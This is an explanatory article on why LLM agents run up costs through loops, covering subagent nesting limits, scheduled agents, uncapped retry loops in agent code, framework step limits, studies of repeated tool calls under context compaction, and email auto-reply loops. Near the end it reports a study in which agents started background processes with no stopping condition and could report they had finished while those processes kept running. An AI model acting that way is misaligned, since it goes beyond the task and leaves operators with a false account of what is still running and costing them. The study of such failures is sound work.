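According to *nested subagents*, a post on the independent blog claudefa.st, Claude Code subagents could not start other subagents until June 2026, when nesting was allowed to a maximum of five generations. If the date is right, the Claude Code recursion that freeCodeCamp places in July 2025 must have worked some other way, perhaps through a script that launched new copies of the program.

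OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes looser defaults on depth. OpenClaw allows five generations and five active children per agent. Those limits alone would permit the full tree of 3,906 agents. A separate cap on how many agents run at once should prevent the whole tree from being active together. But the limit on children counts only active ones, so an agent can start more after the first five finish.

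### Agents that run on a schedule

Scheduled agents accumulate cost even if every run is short and successful. An agent that wakes every half hour runs 48 times a day, or 1,440 times in a 30-day month, whether or not it has anything to do. If each run makes four calls, with S = 10,000 and d = 2,000 as before, it reads 52,000 tokens, which costs about 21 cents at full price or 9 cents with caching. That comes to about $300 a month, or $126 with caching. If the agent's job is to check for new messages, most of that money could easily go to runs that find none.

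Runs cost more if they continue the same conversation, because the history grows with each run and the five-minute cache expires during the half-hour gap between them. In procrastinator_eng's account of a forgotten task, the 46th turn sent 800,000 tokens. At the prices that Zhu and colleagues list for Opus 4.7, storing that many tokens in the five-minute cache would cost $5 for a single call. Starting each run with a fresh context prevents this growth, but the operator still pays for the agent to read its instructions 1,440 times a month.

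*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the model only for the first run. Its system, the LOOP Skill Engine, records every tool call in that run, including its arguments and result. It then puts placeholders where values should change between runs, such as the current time or the output of an earlier step. On later runs, ordinary code fills in the placeholders and repeats the calls in the same order, without the model. If the recorded run contains an error, edits an existing file in place or never writes to a file, the system rejects the recording and goes back to using the model each time.

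The paper's main example is a three-step task that gets the time, fetches the weather for Beijing and writes it to a log. The task took 7.82 seconds on average with the model and 0.90 seconds when replayed. Wang and colleagues replayed one recording 100 times, and it called the same tools in the same order every time. When they deliberately triggered failures, such as a first run that took too long, the scheduler kept running.

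The claimed token savings range from 93% for a daily task to 99.98% for one that runs every five minutes. These percentages depend almost entirely on how often the task runs. If the model runs once instead of 1,440 times, token use will fall by more than 99% for almost any plausible number of tokens per run. The absolute numbers are less believable because the table assumes that an ordinary run takes only 500 tokens. On current Claude models such as Opus 5.5, Anthropic adds 611 tokens to every call to enable tools and describe the one that runs shell commands. A real scheduled agent would probably use far more than 500 tokens per run, so replaying it could save much more money than the table implies.

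The "99% success" in the paper's title has much weaker support. Wang and colleagues' model of success assumes that a replay always works once the first run has been correct, barring infrastructure failures. They don't compare how often agents and replays complete a set of tasks correctly. The 100 identical replays don't test the assumption, since a program can repeat the same three steps perfectly and still log the wrong weather. The system also doesn't check whether the results still make sense, and any inefficient steps from the first run stay in the recording.

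Replays also can't handle branches, so they suit tasks where the steps are always the same. A programmer could write an ordinary script for most of these, and the system's main benefit is that the agent writes it automatically. A replay would not have been enough for the pull-request task that AI Productivity attributes to procrastinator_eng. Ordinary code can look for open requests, but summarising new activity still requires a model. A cheaper arrangement would be a script that checks every half hour and starts the agent only when something has changed.

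## Agent code that has no hard limit

Runaway loops are rarely intentional. The code usually has an exit, but the program can take it only if the model produces the right kind of text. Hou and colleagues searched public agent projects for costly loops without a hard limit and confirmed 68, and the code in their examples looks ordinary.

### Asking again until the answer is usable

One example comes from LiteRAG, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its planner asks a model for a plan and parses the answer, which means converting the text into a structure that the rest of the program can use. In simplified form:

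```
success = false
while not success:
    while not success:
        answer = ask the model for a plan
        try to parse the answer
            if this works: success = true
            if this fails: ignore the error
    if the plan is not acceptable: success = false
```

The inner loop ends when the program can parse the plan, and the outer loop ends when the plan is also acceptable. Neither loop has a maximum number of attempts. The code discards the parser's error message, so the model gets no information about what was wrong with its answer and may well repeat the mistake.

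The other example is from a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers:

```
repeat forever:
    result = ask the model, giving it the message history
    if result has no tool call and no usable text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to the history
    otherwise:
        return result
```

This model does get a correction, but it isn't very informative. Hou and colleagues warn that the loop makes the history longer on every pass. But the added sentence is only about ten tokens long, so a context that started at 10,000 tokens would take about a thousand retries to double. The cost would come mainly from the number of calls.

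Both loops probably work well in testing. Suppose each answer has a probability p of being unusable, independently of the others. The probability that the first n answers are all unusable is pⁿ, and the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − p). If one answer in twenty is unusable, ten failures in a row should happen about once in ten trillion requests, so a cap on attempts looks unnecessary.

The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. A particular request might make the model return an empty answer every time, or might need a plan in a form that the parser can't read. For such a request p could be 0.999, which means an average of a thousand attempts, or 1, in which case the loop never ends.

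### A cap on the wrong loop

Agent programs often contain loops within loops, and a cap on one of them doesn't necessarily limit the others. Suppose a program has one agent write a report and another model judge it:

```
repeat:
    draft = run the writing agent, for at most 10 turns
    verdict = ask the evaluator whether the draft is good enough
until verdict is "yes"
```

The writing agent has a hard limit, but the program restarts it with ten new turns after every rejection. A developer who looks only at the agent would miss that the program can keep running indefinitely. Each pass can use eleven model calls, so a hundred rejections could use 1,100. If every draft takes only four turns, the agent never reaches its cap. Limiting the outer loop to three passes would limit the program to 33 calls.

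The reverse mistake is to cap the outer loop when the repetition happens inside a single step. Hou and colleagues found an example in Bisheng, another GitHub project. Its code includes a wrapper that lets the rest of the program use Moonshot's models in the same way as any other model. When a response contains a web search request, the wrapper adds the request to the history and calls the model again, repeating until a response contains no tool requests. The rest of the program treats all of this as one model call. A cap of ten turns on the agent would therefore allow ten of these steps, any of which could run indefinitely.

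For this reason, Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks (toolkits for building agents) enforce limits wherever one part of a program can restart another. They also recommend passing a shared budget down through the nested parts.

### Why a checker looks for missing limits

A tool that reads an agent's code and predicts whether a run will end would be more useful. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such tool can be right about every program, a result known as the halting problem.

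The proof starts from the assumption that a perfect checker exists, one that correctly outputs "finishes" or "runs forever" for any program and its input. Someone could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code as input and runs the checker to determine what that program would do if it received its own code. Contrary loops forever if the checker's answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

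When Contrary is given its own code as input, it loops forever if the checker outputs "finishes" and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

A checker can still be right about many programs. A loop that counts to ten, for example, will clearly end. The more immediate problem with agents is that the number of passes depends on what the model writes, which doesn't exist yet when the checker reads the code.

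Hou and colleagues avoid the prediction by asking whether a hard limit covers every costly loop. If a loop can make at most N passes and every pass ends, the loop must end, regardless of what the model writes. (The second condition matters because a tool call can hang, so a cap on passes may also need a time limit on each call.)

However, this test also flags loops that would always have ended in practice. A practical checker has to approximate, because a program can calculate its limit in a roundabout way or reset the counter halfway through, and deciding whether a counter always reaches its limit is in general as hard as the halting problem.

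### A search of 6,549 projects

Hou and colleagues built a checker called IAL-Scan and ran it on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with about 33 million lines of code. They chose projects that were built with one of eight agent frameworks and had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. They left out tutorials and isolated examples. The search worked as follows:

1. IAL-Scan reads the code and records every loop, model call, tool call, change to stored data, exit and limit.
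2. It turns these records into a graph. Loops, calls and data updates become points, and a link from one point to another means that the program can go from the first to the second.
3. It looks for cycles, which are groups of points where the program can get from any point to any other and back. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and if it contains a costly call or adds to stored data. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as one that reads a long list page by page.
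4. For each remaining cycle, it works out what makes the program continue and looks for a limit that covers the entire repeated path. In the Nvidia assistant, the exit depends on the model's answer, so it doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the relevant code and can discard a candidate, but can't add one.
6. Two of the researchers independently read the code behind each remaining report.

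The first step requires information about each framework, because a loop in agent code may not look like one. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example in LangGraph, LangChain's toolkit for describing an agent as a graph of steps. One line of code links step "a" to step "b" and another links "b" back to "a", which can create an endless loop without an ordinary loop command such as "while". Without the framework information, IAL-Scan produced 910 candidates instead of 340, and the final reports included only 61 of the 68 confirmed failures.

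The 340 candidates came from 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The loops in the other six reports did have an effective limit, but in a form that IAL-Scan didn't detect, such as a counter outside the loop body.

Retries without a limit, as in LiteRAG, accounted for 25.0% of the confirmed failures, repeated tool calls without a limit for 23.5%, and agent conversations with no cap on turns for 20.6%. The conversations affected the most projects, appearing in 13, compared with 11 for repeated tool calls and 10 for retries. Most of the remaining failures were loops in a workflow, or messages that sent the program back to an earlier step. Only five involved an agent that an evaluator or another part of the program kept restarting.

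The confirmed failures affected only 0.7% of the projects, but that figure doesn't measure the share of agents that can run away.

Hou and colleagues confirmed the failures by reading code. They list exhausted API budgets as an effect of 65 of the 68 failures, but this is a judgement about what could happen. They didn't measure how often anyone triggers these loops or how much they cost. If the Nvidia model almost never returns an empty answer, for instance, that loop might never have wasted a noticeable amount of money.

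The search also missed some failures, and the number is unknown for most of the projects. To look for misses, the researchers ran Codex on the 264 projects with candidates, and separately had GPT-5.5 read files from those projects one at a time. Together the two methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan hadn't reported, and the researchers judged seven of these to be real failures. But Codex hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects, and GPT-5.5 read only 37% of the files. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects this way.

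The filtering by GPT-5.5 adds more uncertainty. In two repeat runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The second repeat produced 70 reports, including ten that weren't among the 68. The original run had six false alarms, so GPT-5.5 had discarded at least four of those ten the first time. Some of the discarded candidates may have been real failures.

The count also leaves out agents that use up a hard limit without making progress, because the study's definition doesn't cover them. The study does show that unlimited loops exist in real projects across all eight frameworks, including one project from a major technology company.

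### Built-in limits in the frameworks

Many developers use an agent loop provided by a framework, often with a limit already set. LangGraph limits the number of steps through the graph. LangChain's reference page *recursion_limit* gives a default of 25, and LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* also describes 25 as the LangGraph default.

LangChain also offers a ready-made agent, create_agent, which runs on LangGraph. UK59 reported in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?* that this agent stopped at 25 steps in October 2025. LangChain has since added a test for create_agent's default settings, but the test's description doesn't give the step limit. The current default could therefore be different, and developers can check it in their installed version.

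OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, limits a run to ten turns by default. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run that exceeds the limit ends with an error unless the developer has prepared an answer to return instead. In version 0.16.0, OpenAI added a setting that removes the limit.

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, limits each agent to 20 passes by default, according to a reply in the forum thread *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end*. Microsoft's AutoGen lets agents work together by talking to each other, and developers can cap the number of turns or define a condition that ends the conversation. Hou and colleagues confirmed 22 failures in AutoGen projects. They accept a framework's default as a valid limit, so AutoGen evidently has no default limit that covers every conversation.

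| Framework | Built-in limit | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps through the graph (`recursion_limit`) | 25 | The run ends with an error |
| LangChain, `create_agent` | Same as LangGraph | 25 in October 2025; may have changed | The run ends with an error |
| LangChain, older `AgentExecutor` | Passes through the loop (`max_iterations`) | On unless the developer disables it | The loop ends |
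| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns (`max_turns`) | 10 | The run ends with an error or returns a prepared answer |
| CrewAI | Passes per agent (`max_iter`) | 20, according to a forum reply | The agent stops iterating |
| AutoGen | Turns, or a condition that ends the conversation | None that covers every conversation | The conversation ends |

The numbers in the table count different things. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run of LangChain's JavaScript version that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without reaching a limit of 50. Another user explained that each model call counts as one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many the agent makes in parallel.

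In the simplest agent, model calls alternate with rounds of tool calls, and a run with n model calls takes 2n steps. A limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls, which is close to OpenAI's ten turns. It doesn't restrict the number of tool calls in each round, so an agent that uses a paid search service could still spend a lot within the limit. LangChain has separate optional limits on model calls and tool calls, and these can end the run without an error. (How high to set such limits is a separate question, which depends on the task.)

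Hou and colleagues confirmed 23 failures in LangGraph projects, more than for any other framework, even though LangGraph should by default stop a run after 25 steps. One possible explanation is that a whole retry loop can sit inside a single LangGraph step, as it appears to in the Nvidia assistant's code. LangGraph would then count one step however many times the program called the model.

That explanation may not fit all 23. Hou and colleagues list a workflow cycle without a verified limit among the causes of 21 of the 68 failures, but LangGraph's default limit should stop a cycle between steps. They don't explain case by case why the default fails to protect the LangGraph projects. If it does protect some of them, those agents would stop with an error after 25 steps, and the correct count of failures would be lower than 68.

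Developers can also undo a limit in how they handle the error, for example when they try to save a run's completed work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's toolkit couldn't recover the final output or the last tool result after reaching the limit. The user tried to continue but got the same error again.

LangGraph can save a run's progress and resume it later with a higher limit, which helps when a person has checked that the task is worth continuing. But if the program catches the error and resumes automatically, with no maximum number of restarts, the 25-step limit applies only to each attempt, and the program as a whole has no hard limit.

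## Why agents repeat themselves without noticing

A missing limit allows a loop to continue, but it doesn't explain why the model keeps requesting the same call. The model retains nothing between calls except what the harness puts in the context, so it can avoid repeating a step only if the context shows that the step already happened and the model uses that information. Chen and colleagues tested both conditions in the *DeLoop* experiments and found that both fail fairly often.

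### A search that could only return the same answer

The test for a looping action ignores differences in spacing or argument order in the call, but the result must match the earlier one character for character. In one small model's runs, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new and so didn't count.

The loop of the server-counting agent described earlier went like this:

1. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at 3,0.
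2. The agent did some other useful work, but didn't mark that server.
3. It ran the same search twice more and got 3,0 both times.
4. Later in the run it marked 3,0 as visited, which broke the loop.

The search tool worked correctly throughout. It would keep returning 3,0 until the agent marked that server, so the second 3,0 was already a clue to what was missing.

### Records that compaction removes

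Chen and colleagues took most of their measurements on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns coding problems into puzzles an agent solves through many small tool calls, and allowed up to 30 rounds per task. When the context included the full history, 29.0% of runs contained at least one looping action.

They then added compaction. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the same model. The share of runs with a loop rose to 57.3%, and to 64.7% with a threshold of 2,048 tokens.

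To find out why, the researchers took 300 decision points from compacted runs and prepared two versions of the context for each, one with the record of the most recent completed call and its result, and one without it. The model chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since the versions differed only in that record, this is strong evidence that losing a record causes repetition.

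The wording of the record mattered much less than whether there was one. At 150 points where an agent had looped, the model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. A summary should therefore prevent repetition almost as well as the original history, provided it mentions the call.

### Records that the model fails to use

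Agents repeat calls even when the earlier call is still in their context word for word. This happened in 29.0% of runs with the full history and 25.2% of compacted runs, so lost records can't explain these loops. In another 32.1% of compacted runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Since the first two rates are close, compaction seems to add loops to those that occur without it.

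A 3.3% chance of repeating a call may sound too small to matter, but an agent takes many steps. If the chance were 3.3% at each of 12 steps, independently, about a third of runs would contain a repeat. The full-history runs lasted 12 steps on average, and 29.0% of them looped. (This is only a rough comparison, because the 3.3% comes from compacted runs and covers only the latest call.)

A record of a call also seems to do less to prevent a repeat as more history follows it. Immediately after a call, the model repeated it in 4.9% of samples. Chen and colleagues also tested later points in the same runs where the agent had looped, and there the rate was 16.5% even with the complete history. Because they chose those points for their loops, the rate at a typical step would be lower.

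At points where calling a tool again had already returned something different, the model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples, about three times as often as at the looping points. So it made some use of results and could partly tell a reasonable second check from a pointless one.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* that missing information is only part of the problem. They ran a different model, MiniMax-M3, in a set of simulated apps called AppWorld, and compared summarising the history with deleting the oldest messages. At limits of roughly 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, deletion worked as well as summarising or slightly better, even though it throws away more. Summarising was clearly better only at about 2,000 tokens, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summarising and 42.2% with deletion.

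The agents in AppWorld could look up deleted facts again, which must have helped. Min and colleagues also suggest that a word-for-word record of recent steps shows the model where it is in the task, and that a summary makes this less clear. They restarted agents from 590 points just before and just after compaction, and found more repeated and blocked actions in the runs that started after it. But they acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of summaries omitting or distorting information.

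### Attempts to break the loop

Chen and colleagues tried many ways to reduce loops. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-8B, with compaction at 4,096 tokens unless stated otherwise.

| Change | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 15.00 | 25.1% |
| Full history, no compaction | 29.0% | 12.23 | 31.7% |
| Ledger of actions already tried | 62.7% | 15.51 | 23.3% |
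| Blocker for duplicate calls | 5.7%, counting only calls that ran | 14.71 | 25.3% |
| Reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 14.85 | 23.7% |
| Ending the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 13.08 | 21.7% |
| More randomness in the model's output | 63.3% | 16.99 | 29.3% |
| Training on the agent's own recoveries | 6.1% | 4.67 | 25.9% |

The ledger didn't help, although it is the obvious remedy for lost records. Summaries with a trace of every executed call, or with warnings about earlier actions, did only slightly better than ordinary ones, at 52.0% and 54.0%. Each figure comes from a single run through the 300 tasks, so the ledger may not really be worse than an ordinary summary. But none of the three formats came close to the 29.0% achieved with the full history.

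The blocker skips a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. It stopped most looping actions from running, but the model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. (Both figures include repeats that might have returned something new.) The run took almost as many steps as the one without the blocker and used slightly more tokens. A blocker can therefore protect a database or a paid search service from useless requests, but in this test it did not reduce the model bill.

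Reminders have worked better elsewhere. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that runs DNA-sequencing software and tends to repeat a tool call after it should have finished. When the harness detected this, it prompted the model to write a summary. The harness intervened 14 times in six sessions, and the loop stopped after 12 of those interventions. A plausible reason is that this agent only needed to report what it had done, whereas the CodeGym agent still had to work out what to do next.

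Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 12 loops would have ended anyway. *RADAgent* also includes a controlled test, but it used two simulated models, one that always obeyed the reminder and one that always ignored it. That test checks the harness code but gives little evidence of how often a real model would respond to the reminder.

### Training on recoveries

The most effective remedy used the agent's own loops as training data. Chen and colleagues paired each looping action with the first later action in the same run that was different and wasn't itself a loop. They then trained the model to prefer the later action in the situation where it had looped. In the server example, the model is trained to prefer marking the server over repeating the search. The method doesn't require checking whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

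The training method is called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(β · [log(p(recovery) / p₀(recovery)) − log(p(loop) / p₀(loop))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an action after the same history, and p₀ is the original model's probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers set the constant β to 0.05. The quantity shrinks as the recovery becomes more likely relative to the loop. This can happen even if both become less likely, as long as the loop's probability falls by a larger factor.

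This pattern appears in the training logs, where the log-probability of the recovery fell by 7 on average and that of the looping action fell by 92. The model learned to avoid the loop but didn't become more likely to make the recovery it had been shown. At 250 points where an agent had looped, the trained model repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, and made the recorded recovery about as often as before. It submitted a final answer at 24.0% of those points, up from 3.6%.

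That helps explain why the trained agent needed only a third as many steps. It also suggests that the method could make the agent give up too early. With a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step), only 0.7% of runs had loops, but the agent took just 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of the tasks, fewer than before training.

### Whether loops cause failure

If loops were the main reason for failure, removing them should make agents much more successful. On Qwen3-8B it barely did.

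| Model, with compaction | Runs with a loop, before and after training | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |

Training reduced the share of looping runs by 51.2 percentage points, but the success rate rose by only 0.8 points. In a separate set of compacted Qwen3-8B runs, 84.9% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 67.7% of runs without one. If loops caused that entire 17.2-point gap, training should have raised the success rate by about 8.8 points (0.512 × 17.2).

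Removing the loops does not seem to have produced gains that the trained agent then lost by finishing too early. The researchers checked the 164 tasks on which it answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps, and the untrained agent solved the same share in 13.0 steps. The comparison could have missed a difference of up to about six points in either direction, but the simplest reading is that most of the untrained agent's extra steps achieved nothing, and that it would have failed many of these tasks with or without a loop.

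For the larger Qwen3-14B, the same estimate predicts a gain of 7.1 points, close to the actual gain of 7.2. But removing loops can't explain the whole gain. When Qwen3-14B was trained on pairs from the smaller model instead, its loop rate fell further, to 9.3%, yet its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below where it started. What the model learns to do instead of looping probably matters, though with 300 tasks some of the difference could be chance.

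Agents can also solve more tasks without looping less. After training only on pairs from other benchmarks, Qwen3-8B still looped in 55.3% of its CodeGym runs but solved 31.3% of the tasks. Adding randomness to the model's output raised both its loop rate and its success rate.

The results suggest that the smallest models loop mostly because they can't solve the task. A more capable model may lose some tasks it could otherwise have solved because repeated calls use up its 30 rounds, though this mechanism is a guess. The effect on token use is much clearer, as the trained Qwen3-8B used about half as many tokens for the same success.

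Only exact repeats give much reason for suspicion, because trying variations is often a sensible way to explore. Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as the same call with slightly different arguments. In full-history runs, these were more common in tasks the agent solved, while exact loops were more common in tasks it failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs contained repeated steps.

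### How far this applies to frontier agents

A model with 8 billion parameters and a 4,096-token threshold doesn't represent current coding agents well. Chen and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini models, including the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the full history, 21.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs contained a loop. On the 139 tasks where compaction occurred, its loop rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.1% on the same tasks without compaction.

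Loops were also more strongly associated with failure for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Qwen3-8B. With compaction on, Gemini failed 47.6% of the runs in which it looped and 11.7% of those in which it didn't. A better model solves nearly all the easy tasks, so its loops may occur mainly on the hard ones. The stronger association therefore doesn't necessarily mean that loops do more harm to a better model.

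The Gemini runs compacted the history at 1,400 tokens because they were too short to reach a normal threshold. In the Claude Code and Codex logs discussed earlier, the context grew by more than that in an average step. An agent with a context of several hundred thousand tokens would lose its records far less often, though it would have much more history to search through. For such an agent, the 21.3% figure is probably a better guide than the 61.9%, since it doesn't depend on compaction.

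Compaction does affect newer models at less extreme settings. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, running every task three times. With smaller contexts, both models were less consistent between attempts and took extra steps, apparently to recover lost information. Most compactions did little damage, but a few caused most of the serious problems, which would fit an agent that usually works well but very occasionally gets badly stuck. Larger contexts may not prevent looping in every model, however. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with full history and 43.7% of runs with compaction.

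None of these experiments shows how long a frontier agent would stay in a loop. A run counts as looping after a single useless repeat, and the CodeGym harness ended every Qwen run after 30 rounds. Looping Qwen3-8B runs contained an average of 6.5 looping actions, which is wasteful but too few to count as a runaway loop.

The risk seems to grow as a run gets longer. In compacted runs, looping actions rose from 4.1% of the first five steps to 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. In runs that kept the full history, they rose from 2.3% to 13.9%. Hard tasks produce longer runs, which may account for part of the rise. The most useful measurement for judging the danger would be the same curve for a leading model over hundreds of steps, but nobody has published one.

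### Failing to recognise the end

An agent can also continue because it doesn't recognise that the task is finished. MAST, a Berkeley classification of failures in multi-agent systems, lists this separately from repeating steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which uses MAST, puts step repetition at 15.7% and unawareness of termination conditions at 12.4%, apparently as shares of all the failures found rather than of runs. These figures show that both problems are common, but the labels don't explain why they happen.

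Min and colleagues tested whether summarizing an agent's history makes it less likely to stop. They took the last decision before an agent had ended its run and gave the model different versions of the history, at a limit of about 2,000 tokens. The model ended the run in 44.6% of samples with a summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with only the most recent messages. Summarizing the history therefore makes it harder for the model to stop as well as to avoid repeats, though the model also carried on in a third of the samples when it had the full history.

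Recent messages contain less information about the whole task than summaries do, but they may show more clearly that the last required action has just succeeded. Min and colleagues found that the problem was worst when the task needed no written answer, only a signal that the work was complete. In those cases, the model given a summary often took another action or added unnecessary text.

### Repetition that reinforces itself

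Well before agents became common, language models that always chose the most probable next word tended to get stuck repeating one sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. After a single repetition, the model gave more than 90% of the sentence's words a higher probability than it had the first time. The probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. This happened even when the sentences were strings of random words.

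Language models learn from ordinary text that something which has appeared before is likely to appear again, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. An agent's history of identical calls resembles a repeated sentence, so it could have the same effect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) links repetition in text to loops in agents. It notes that newer models have largely overcome the text problem, although it returns in different forms in models that reason at length.

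This explanation remains a conjecture for agents, and some evidence from *DeLoop* points against it. If copying were the main cause, the record of a call should make the model more likely to repeat it. Chen and colleagues found instead that removing the record raised repetition from 3.3% to 48.8%. When they penalized words that had already appeared, the loop rate rose to 65.7%. Self-reinforcement could still take over after the tenth or hundredth identical call. Testing that would require varying the number of earlier repeats while keeping everything else the same.

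An agent may also repeat itself because its input hardly changes. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied a model that chose which joints to act on, and counted a loop when a sequence of three or more actions occurred twice in a trial. The model looped less when some noise was added to its observations, and conditions with fewer loops had higher success (a correlation of −0.69). But extra randomness in Qwen3-8B's output raised its loop rate, so adding randomness doesn't reliably prevent loops.

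### Training that may reward persistence

Many developers suspect that agents keep going because training rewarded them for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a reward. If the reward depends only on whether the agent eventually solves the task, another attempt can't reduce the reward and might earn it, so training could favour trying again over giving up.

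This is plausible but remains conjecture. The closest evidence concerns reasoning rather than tool calls. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier project, RAGEN, showed that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to penalise every looping action, which cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 15.0%. A single reward for each whole run cut it only to 47.3%. These results show that training can discourage loops, but they don't show that earlier training caused them. A proper test would train the same model with and without a penalty for each step, then give both versions impossible tasks.

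### Neither a clock nor a bill

An agent's model receives only text, so it can't look at a clock as a person could after spending all afternoon on a failing repair. The context includes the time and the amount spent only if the harness adds them. The model could count its own calls from the history, but compaction may remove them.

Even when messages arrive hours apart, models often fail to take the delay into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations where the right tool call depended on how much time had passed. Some relied on old information they should have checked again, and others repeated a check when the earlier answer was still good enough. The second mistake produces unnecessary calls, although the experiment didn't look at runaway runs.

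Models are also poor at judging how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget at each step, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at these predictions (about 0.35), so more capable agents may not be better at recognising a hopeless attempt.

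Part of the difficulty is that token use is unpredictable. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent can use more than ten times as many tokens in one attempt at a task as in another. The harness could show the agent a running total, but these studies don't establish how many loops that would end.

An agent may also start a process that continues after its own run has ended. *Agents of Chaos* gave agents access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. In response to harmless requests, they readily started background processes with no stopping condition, which turned short tasks into open-ended ones. The agent can then report that it has finished, and nothing in its context will show that the process is still running.

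## Automated systems that keep answering each other

A runaway loop can form between two programs even when neither is stuck and each responds sensibly to every message, because each response becomes the other program's next input. Email administrators faced this problem long before anyone connected two language models, and their rules show what it takes to stop such an exchange.

### Mail loops

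Suppose Ann emails Ben just before she goes on holiday, and both have switched on an out-of-office notice. Ben's mail program answers Ann with his notice. Ann's program answers that notice with hers, Ben's program answers hers, and so on. At one message every ten seconds, the two programs would send 8,640 messages a day.

Error messages can cause the same problem. When a mail server has accepted a message but can't deliver it, it sends a notification, called a bounce, to the sender's return address. If that address doesn't work either, a poorly designed server would respond to the failed bounce with another bounce.

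Two internet standards contain most of the rules against this. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, covers programs that answer mail, and Klensin (2008), in *SMTP*, covers how servers pass messages to each other. Their main rules are:

- A program that answers mail should add the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" to the header, the part of a message that holds technical information. Scheduled messages that don't answer anything should have "auto-generated" instead.
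- Such a program should not answer a message that has this mark, unless the mark's value is "no".
- A bounce must have an empty return address, and a server must not send a bounce to an empty address. Automatic replies may use an empty return address too. (Servers pass this address along separately from the "From" line that people see.)
- An out-of-office program should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default.
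- Every server that handles a message adds a "Received" line to it, and a server can reject a message that has too many. Klensin recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines.

The mark would stop Ann and Ben's exchange after Ben's first notice, but only if his program adds it and hers checks for it. The seven-day rule would work even if Ben's program ignored every standard, because Ann's would send him one notice and then no more for a week.

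Counting "Received" lines stops servers that forward a single message in a circle. It wouldn't help Ann and Ben, because each notice is a new message with a new set of lines. Klensin describes the method as effective but rarely optimal, which seems fair, since servers could needlessly forward a message a hundred times before one rejects it.

Moore also covers exchanges in which the replies multiply, which programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode". Suppose three members of a mailing list have programs that automatically reply to the whole list. A message from a fourth member triggers three replies, and each of those triggers two more from the other two programs, so the tenth round alone has 1,536 messages. Moore therefore recommends that an automatic reply go to a single address, and that an out-of-office program reply only if the incoming message names its owner's address as a recipient,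 which mail sent to a list usually doesn't.

Most of these rules are recommendations. Moore acknowledges that they limit the damage but don't prevent every attack, because anyone can forge an email address.

### When an exchange dies out

Whether an exchange ends depends mainly on how many replies each message triggers. Call the average g. The original message triggers g replies on average, those trigger g² more, and the expected total, including the original, is:

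1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − g), the same formula as for a program that keeps asking a model until it gets a usable answer.

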